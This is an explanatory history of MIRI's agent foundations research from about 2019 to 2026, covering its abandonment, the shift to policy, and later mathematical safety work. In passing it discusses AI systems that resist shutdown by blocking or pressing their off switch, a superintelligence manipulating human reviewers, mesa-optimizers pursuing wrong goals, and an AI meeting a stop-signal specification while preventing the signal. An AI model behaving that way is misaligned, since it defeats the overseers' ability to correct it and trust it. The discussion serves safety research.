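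"Risks from Learned Optimization" presented little empirical evidence. Researchers had built networks with built-in planning procedures and had shown that some networks could learn to optimize. But nobody had found a large network that had developed its own harmful goal, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions for mesa-optimization, in which a trained model is itself an optimizer, were very poorly understood. They also drew an analogy to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use birth control, and acknowledged that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny.

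Still, researchers could test parts of the argument on real systems, which had rarely been possible with MIRI's earlier theory. Within a few years, others had trained game-playing agents that chased the wrong target much as in the maze. Those experiments showed that learned behavior could go wrong in new surroundings, but they didn't settle whether the agents were searching for anything internally. Settling that would require looking inside the networks, which Amodei had considered the main point of the argument in 2013.

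### "Largely failed"

The private program lasted about four years. In December 2019 MIRI still reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

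Soares described the project as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on anything like gradient descent. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work was also slow, and given how soon he thought AGI might arrive, he considered it better to give up on it and look for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. His statement did not mention GPT-3, which had appeared about seven months earlier, so its influence on the decision is unclear.

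The admission is credible because it could easily have put donors off. It is less informative about why the project failed, since MIRI had published so little of the work.

The statement covered only the directions MIRI had started in 2017, not mathematical agent theory as a whole. MIRI gave up its main attempt to supply an alternative to deep learning in time. Soares had told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that he was relatively optimistic about basic research changing what kind of AI came first, and MIRI's 2017 strategy depended on this. By the end of 2020, he and Yudkowsky no longer had a plan for making that happen.

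MIRI kept most of its other reasons. It remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the field's proposals for aligning AI, and did not take its own failure as a sign that they were any better. It still wanted the first AGI to rest on foundations that people could align, and it expected its next projects to differ from those popular elsewhere. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the abandoned project.

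The public work on agents also continued, and MIRI named two examples from that year as the most interesting. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" is about the boundary between an agent and its world. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way the rest of the world could be, and the resulting world in each cell. The same world can be divided into agent and environment in many ways, each with its own table. The theory studies how these tables are related, whereas AIXI starts with one fixed division.

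Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" was about agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Emmy is one, since her hypotheses can't include it. Roughly, an infra-Bayesian agent works with a range of probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, and it must choose between $4.50 for certain and $10 if the coin lands heads. The bet could be worth as little as $4 on average, so the agent takes the $4.50. An ordinary Bayesian who settled on 50% would value the bet at $5 and take it.

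Other MIRI researchers were studying the methods that competing groups proposed for aligning trained systems. Evan Hubinger, lead author on the 2019 paper, said his biggest project of 2020 was probably a survey of 11 such proposals. MIRI considered hosting a wider range of approaches but had not decided on a new plan. Some of the people who had worked on the 2017 program left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI did not hold its usual winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors.

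## 2021 to 2026: the end of MIRI's program and later judgments of the choice

In September 2021, nine months after Soares announced that MIRI's main project had "largely failed", Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat. One participant asked how he would reassign everyone working on alignment if it were up to him. He replied, "I don't know," and called the situation "incredibly grim".

In the transcript, which MIRI published, he also described how his picture of AI had changed. It had been "very unpleasantly surprising" to him how simple an architecture could be and still produce systems that generalize, and how fast those systems improved with more computing power. In 2008 he had argued to Robin Hanson that fast progress would come from an AI improving itself. He now thought a system might reach human ability, or somewhat more, just by getting bigger. (He thought events had turned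 out even further from Hanson's view than his own position had been.)

Yudkowsky considered the problem mainly technical. If a careful company built AGI first and refused to run it at full power, he expected somebody else to build one between three months and two years later. He thought that aligning a system strong enough to prevent this would take longer than that. When a guest asked whether frightening the public might slow everyone down, Yudkowsky doubted it. He thought a delay would do little good if nobody knew how to use it, and that officials might conclude that their own government had to build AGI first.

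### Proofs about a trained network

Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper had predicted that advanced AIs would protect their goals, joined the discussion under his own name. He was much more optimistic because he still believed in proof. Under his plan, hardware would check a proof that an AI would stay within certain limits before anyone could run it. Omohundro pointed out that a 500-line program can check all the roughly 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. An early language model could already prove 56% of them.

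Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would say, and told Omohundro that floating-point error wasn't what would kill anyone. If a unit in a neural network computes $2x-y$ from two inputs between 0 and 1, you can prove that its output always lies between −1 and 2, and similar methods can bound the output of a whole network. But nobody knows which combination of a network's numbers, if any, represents an intention to hurt people, so nobody can state the theorem that would rule it out.

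Omohundro's answer was to constrain behavior. To prove that a robot butler won't leave the house, you need a formal description of the house, the robot's location and its software. He saw writing such a description as a more careful version of what engineers already do. This seems right for a limit as simple as staying in the house, but less so for one such as "does not manipulate its owner". Yudkowsky added that even if an AI had a readable goal, the theorem would be about the AI's own description of the world, which might be inaccurate.

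Omohundro agreed that scaling up the neural networks of the time would be dangerous, but he expected people to replace them fairly soon with something more efficient and easier to prove things about. Yudkowsky, who in 2013 had wanted theorems about an AI's reasoning, now argued that no available theorem about the systems people were building would make them safe.

### The list of June 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. One of them is that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent mathematical formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to get itself shut down.

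For example, a robot might get 10 points for fetching coffee, and its designers have to decide how many points, $u$, it gets if somebody switches it off first.

- If $u$ is less than 10, the robot has a reason to block the switch.
- If $u$ is more than 10, it has a reason to press the switch itself, or to frighten someone into pressing it.
- If $u$ is exactly 10, it has no reason to do either. But it also has no reason to repair a broken switch, or to put one in a successor.

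MIRI had discussed the shutdown button with Jacob Steinhardt in 2013 as an open problem, and it was still unsolved in 2022. Yudkowsky thought the problem was hard because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, so a willingness to be switched off conflicts with the rest of its reasoning.

In the same list he allowed experiments a limited role. If researchers correctly foresee a problem that would normally appear only in a dangerous AI, they can try to produce it earlier, in a weak one. This helps if they have foreseen all the important problems, can produce them, and find solutions that still work on the strong AI, which he thought sounded "kinda hard".

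Paul Christiano replied that month. He agreed with much of the list but objected that Yudkowsky tended to blur two claims. One is that people must align the first really dangerous AI without a failed attempt to learn from. The other is that they can't learn much about alignment from experiments before then. The first claim had been part of the case for theory since 2001, and it does not imply the second.

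Yudkowsky had also lost faith in recruitment. MIRI had spent years looking for exceptional mathematicians, but he now doubted that paying famous geniuses $5 million each would help, because people who excel in fields with quick feedback might not do as well without it. He wrote that he had tried very hard to find a replacement for himself, and that nobody else had produced the list.

### From research to politics

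That April, Yudkowsky had urged his readers to think in terms of "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarizes part of his advice as maximizing the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of survival. On this scale, going from 0.01% to 0.02% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%, since each doubles the odds. This advice gives people a way to keep working when success is very unlikely, but it doesn't tell them what to work on.

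MIRI got its answer in 2023, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive, and the public took the danger more seriously, than some of its staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

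In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In a poll of most of its researchers the previous fall, the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years, and one researcher estimated 52.

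In a footnote, Bourgon reported that Soares and Yudkowsky went further and believed people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They thought humanity should first make some people smarter, for instance by uploading their minds to computers, and leave alignment to them. In 2012, by contrast, the institute had hoped that olympiad medalists would be intelligent enough to do this work.

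Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart thought research was what MIRI did best in the long run, and wanted it to hire more people for experiments. She also thought its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism about alignment and, relatively speaking, growing hope for an international agreement. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic in a 2021 chat, and his opinion of public campaigns had changed much more than his view of alignment. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

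The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in the time available. Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. They called the team's work "stellar".

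One reader asked why MIRI would stop supporting research on problems it thinks somebody has to solve, when the benefit of a pause is that people can use the extra time. Rob Bensinger answered that MIRI still paid for some alignment research and might pay for more, including work that would be valuable only if there was a pause. But he said its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he personally was glad it existed.

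Abram Demski, co-author of "Embedded Agency", wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, when he had been out of work for a little over a month. The decision to leave had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had then taken up more. He had no funding yet but was going back to research anyway.

By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025. Late that year, MIRI (2025) had about seven people working full time on communication and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to stop superintelligence development. MIRI also supported "a small amount" of alignment research by its own staff. It expected to spend about $7.1 million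 that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations. Tallinn was therefore helping to fund MIRI's communication work, although he was one of the donors who had asked for tools instead of awareness in 2011.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June update, mostly reports this kind of work. MIRI had started a daily news service called AI StopWatch and had used an article in *The Hill* to ask the US government to lead a worldwide halt. Its governance team had six papers on that subject at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a more conventional academic setting than most of MIRI's mathematics ever had.

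### A defense of the mathematics

David Manheim, who had co-written the 2022 survey of the arguments for HRAD, argued in 2023 that it was too early to give up on the research, even though MIRI had lost hope in it. Nobody knew when superintelligent AI would arrive, and if it took decades, there would be time for theory to matter. Methods that work on AI of roughly human ability may not work on something far more capable. He thought policy and human supervision could keep the weaker systems under control for perhaps ten or twenty years, but that people would need something better after that.

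He also thought that work on the mathematics would take little away from the rest of the field. Work on language models was no longer short of money, and many of the people who could contribute to the theory would not be equally good at training networks. This was the earlier argument from neglectedness, applied to a field that now had far more people.

Manheim also claimed that research on trained systems often takes up problems that theorists had identified years earlier. When readers asked for examples, he suggested two. One was research on the insides of neural networks, which people pursue partly because they worry about deception. The other was research on systems that learn the wrong goal, which he considered a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimizes for it. MIRI's quantilizers, which choose at random among good plans,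 were an early response to the same law.

A critic answered that these were examples of useful concepts, and that hardly any of the early work on deception or Goodhart's law was mathematics. Manheim replied that a few years earlier people had called all of this "mathematical" safety research, and that he didn't mind if the critic preferred "conceptual". The distinction matters a good deal for judging MIRI's choice, because if the benefit came from essays about deceptive machines, MIRI could have had it without hiring logicians. Manheim's best example is the quantilizer, since Jessica Taylor proved a result about it, and even Yudkowsky, who dismissed most of the field's work in 2021, called it useful.

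Another reader agreed with Manheim but had kept several ideas about agents private for over a year, because they might help someone build a more capable AI. It is hard to study the limits of a planning procedure without learning how to plan better. Manheim had counted the low risk of advancing AI capabilities as an advantage of theory.

### Trained networks as the object of theory

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked how an ideal agent should reason, whatever it was built from. Much of the newer mathematical work starts instead from neural networks, which by 2025 people were already using widely but could not explain.

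In November and December 2025, the University of Sydney held a six-week program called *Focus Period, "Mathematical Science of AI Safety"*, run by the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. In the program description, organizers Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson wrote that people don't understand what neural networks do, or how they learn, well enough to judge the risks of adopting them quickly. They also wrote that many mathematicians wanted to help but had no clear way into the subject.

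Several of the talks were about singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe models with more than one best setting of their weights. For example, suppose the right output is always zero, and every input is 1 or −1 at random. A network that adds two weighted inputs has an average squared error of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, so its only perfect setting has both weights at zero. If a network instead multiplies a single input by both weights, its error is $(w_1w_2)^2$. Every setting with either weight at zero is then perfect, and these settings form a cross when plotted.

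If you choose both weights at random between −1 and 1, the chance of a very small error is quite different in the two networks:

| Error below | Weights added | Weights multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

As the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this chance shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$ is called the "learning coefficient", and a lower one means good settings are easier to hit. Both networks have two weights, but $\lambda$ is 1 for the first and ½ for the second, where the chance also includes a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

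For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, $\lambda$ acts as a penalty for complexity. After $n$ examples, the learner approximately favors the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average error per example, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a network could solve a task properly or by a shortcut. The shortcut has an average error that is higher by 0.001, but its learning coefficient is lower by 20. After 10,000 examples, the error costs the shortcut 10 points and its simplicity saves it 184, so the learner prefers the shortcut. After a million, the error costs it 1,000 points and simplicity saves it only 276, so the learner prefers the proper solution. The way it solves the task has changed although nobody altered the task or the training method.

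This matters for safety because a system may behave well for one reason early in training and for another later. The theory also gives people something to measure. In Sydney, Chris Elliott presented experiments that support using the learning coefficient for systems that learn by trial and error. But the formula is about Bayesian learning, and people train real networks by gradient descent. Ronan Hitchcock asked whether training really is Bayesian learning. He also noted that the usual methods seem able to measure such quantities in very large networks, though nobody fully understands why. Simon Pepin Lehalleur said that the theory does not by itself explain how the structure of a computation shows up in the geometry. So a researcher might detect that a network has changed its method without learning what the new method is for.

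Speakers in Sydney also covered the older theory. Marcus Hutter spoke about AIXI, and Vanessa Kosoy gave seven talks, several on problems from MIRI's 2014 agenda. AIXI's beliefs and goals are about its own actions and observations. Kosoy wanted a theory of agents whose goals are about the world itself, which is what the imaginary diamond-making computer lacked. She also spoke about Newcomb's paradox, in which a very reliable predictor offers you an open box with $1,000 and a closed box, and has put $1 million in the closed one only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000. The puzzle matters for an AI because other programs may be able to predict what it does by reading its code.

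In her last talk, Kosoy argued that in the long run people can probably avoid the danger of unaligned superintelligence only by building an aligned one, and that this will take conceptual breakthroughs and strict mathematical standards. MIRI had said much the same in 2014. By contrast, Chris Olah spoke about looking inside trained networks. Olah co-founded Anthropic and was one of the advisors who had reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Yudkowsky had expected Olah's work to be "far too little done far too late", but thought it was at least on the way to something important.

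The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, also studies trained networks. Its theorists want to estimate what a network will do by reasoning about its weights instead of sampling its outputs. If a network does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly miss it, so an estimate that doesn't rely on tests could be very valuable. Yudkowsky wanted proofs for a similar reason in 2013, but the center accepts arguments weaker than proof and applies them to trained networks. Christiano left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

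Public money now pays for some of this research. The UK government's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in 2025, a fund of about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. Edmund Lau, who works at the institute, helped lead its call for research on learning theory. The British research agency ARIA pays for work on mathematical guarantees for AI. ALTER (2024), Manheim's nonprofit in Israel, said it was "very excited" about ARIA's funding and was moving its own research on infra-Bayesianism into a separate organization. The theorists also have their own conference, ILIAD, which first met in Berkeley in 2024.

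In 2013, MIRI could say that nobody else would do this work. By 2025, universities and a government were helping to fund mathematical safety research, much of it on the kind of system MIRI had hoped people would not build.

### Machines that prove theorems

Soares and Fallenstein had also chosen their topics partly because they did not think people could safely leave this work to an AI. That assumption looks more open to question now that AI systems do original mathematics. In its June 2026 update, MIRI mentioned that an OpenAI model had solved a well-known Erdős problem that people had been unable to solve, and pointed readers to a staff memo on what this meant for AI's capabilities.

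Some people had already connected this sort of progress to agent foundations. In 2024, a reader who learned that MIRI was dropping its agent foundations team drafted an open letter in protest. The letter argued that the research might be critical, and that it had to be ready if there was a period in which AI could do much of the work but was not yet dangerous. On this view, a half-finished theory is more valuable than it used to be, since AI might be able to finish it. The reader never published the letter, having decided after talking to the team that the team would be better off independent.

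In 2023, Manheim agreed that language models could speed up theoretical safety work, but he expected them to speed up work on AI capabilities at least as much. He therefore thought the net effect would be bad and preferred a pause.

In 2021 a guest suggested that people could check an AI's arguments and proofs even if they couldn't have found them. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could fool its readers or manipulate them in ways they wouldn't understand afterwards, so they would need to know it was aligned before reading anything it wrote. But Christiano thought that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than doing it.

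Formal proofs are the best case for Christiano's position. A short program can check a proof line by line, and a superintelligence can't persuade it to accept a bad one. You can therefore rely on a theorem proved in a language like Lean even if an untrustworthy machine wrote the proof, but it may not be the theorem you needed. For example, an AI could provably meet Steinhardt's 2013 specification for obeying a stop signal and still keep people from sending one.

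So the old assumption is now much weaker for proving theorems than for deciding which theorems to prove. In Levine's example of programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, an automated system can now write the proofs, but only because people had already worked out precisely what the programs should do. MIRI saw that earlier step, which it called deconfusion, as its real work. But it recruited people mainly for their mathematical talent, and machines have made their most obvious progress in mathematics by proving things.

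### Four explanations of the original choice

People have since disagreed about why MIRI chose mathematics, and both MIRI and its critics have sometimes relied on doubtful memories. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that it was founded to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible and turned to alignment "around 2003", but Yudkowsky had published a book-length design for a friendly AI in 2001. In late 2025, a critic wrote that Yudkowsky had still favored symbolic AI over deep learning in about 2015. The critic later looked up the old Facebook comments and warned readers not to rely on that recollection.

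MIRI itself describes the research as a good bet that ran out of time. During a 2025 fundraiser, a prospective donor asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded. An employee, speaking only for himself, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He also described the later private program as the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

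Lack of time is a good but incomplete explanation of why MIRI stopped. Soares and Yudkowsky would not go back to the work even if governments gave them the time. They want to wait for more intelligent people. In 2021 Yudkowsky also said he wasn't sure what to try. By then the program's strongest believers seem to have found the problem harder than they had expected, as well as more urgent.

The second explanation is that MIRI wrongly forecast how people would build AI. In a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Clara Collier complained that Yudkowsky had imagined hand-coded systems in 2008 and had reached the same conclusions even though people had since built something completely different. She also thought that training AI on human writing might make it safer, since the writing contains human values.

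The MIRI employee answered that the type of AI was never crucial to the argument. He said that someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. He also argued that if alignment is hard even when people understand every part of a machine, it must be harder when they train a machine without understanding how it works inside. MIRI's critics in the same discussion were not satisfied. One agreed that AI will be hard to make safe, but thought that the much stronger claim that it will kill everyone has to depend on how actual systems work.

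Both sides were arguing about whether AI is dangerous, but the forecast mattered a lot to the narrower question of what to research. A theory of how to design a reliable reasoner is most useful to people who design one, and the employee himself conceded that the type of AI could determine whether anyone can align it. Yudkowsky's remark in 2021 that simple architectures had surprised him is the best evidence that the forecast was wrong, because he had no reason to invent it. But MIRI kept working on agent theory for years after Muehlhauser said in 2013 that the easiest route to AI was probably a pile of machine learning, so the forecast can't be the whole explanation.

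Richard Ngo made a related criticism that would apply even without the shift to deep learning. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, which So8res posted, he said that Yudkowsky's early writings on self-improvement had relied too heavily on one very powerful abstraction. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's summary, describes Ngo as thinking that such ideas are either wrong or messier to apply to the real world than Yudkowsky believed. If he was right, the mistake was expecting any advanced AI to be close enough to the ideal for theorems about the ideal to apply.

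A less flattering explanation is that MIRI's researchers did what they were good at. Some of the best evidence comes from Taylor, who wrote in 2017 that she strongly preferred theory to experiments and kept leaving the machine learning agenda for mathematical problems. Someone who defended agent foundations in the discussion of Manheim's argument similarly admitted that researchers in the field had mostly studied ideal agents because the mathematics was manageable, and that the mathematics for realistic ones "simply isn't there yet".

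Yudkowsky has made the same accusation against everyone else, complaining in his 2022 list that people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. Such preferences probably explain MIRI researchers' choice of problems better than they explain the organization's decisions. MIRI moved to software in 2017 and to politics in 2023, and a group that only wanted to do mathematics would have done neither. Demski went back to his research without a salary, but an outsider can't tell whether he was following his taste or his convictions.

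The last explanation is that MIRI was too isolated to find out it was wrong. Its researchers did not depend on journals or university departments, and from 2017 they kept most new results private. In the comments on the team's departure in 2024, one reader complained that MIRI tended to ignore its strongest critics. Another replied that MIRI had published more dialogues with critics than almost any other organization in the field.

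Yudkowsky would say that academic feedback is worse than none. He told his guests in 2021 that researchers like projects sure to end in a publishable paper, a preference that "rules out all real research". He has a point about incentives, and Soares had described how journals rejected MIRI's papers because of the papers' motivation. But Yudkowsky also wrote in 2022 that the people who can do core alignment research are those who could have written his list unprompted, a standard that makes it easy to discount colleagues who disagree.

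MIRI heard most of the objections in person from Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei by 2013, and Open Philanthropy paid for a careful review in 2016. But MIRI's researchers could not find out from the work itself whether they were wrong. A theorem about an ideal agent can be correct but irrelevant to real agents, and a referee cannot tell from the proof whether it is relevant. MIRI's secrecy made this problem worse, but it began four years after MIRI chose mathematics, so it better explains why MIRI took so long to change course than why it made that choice.
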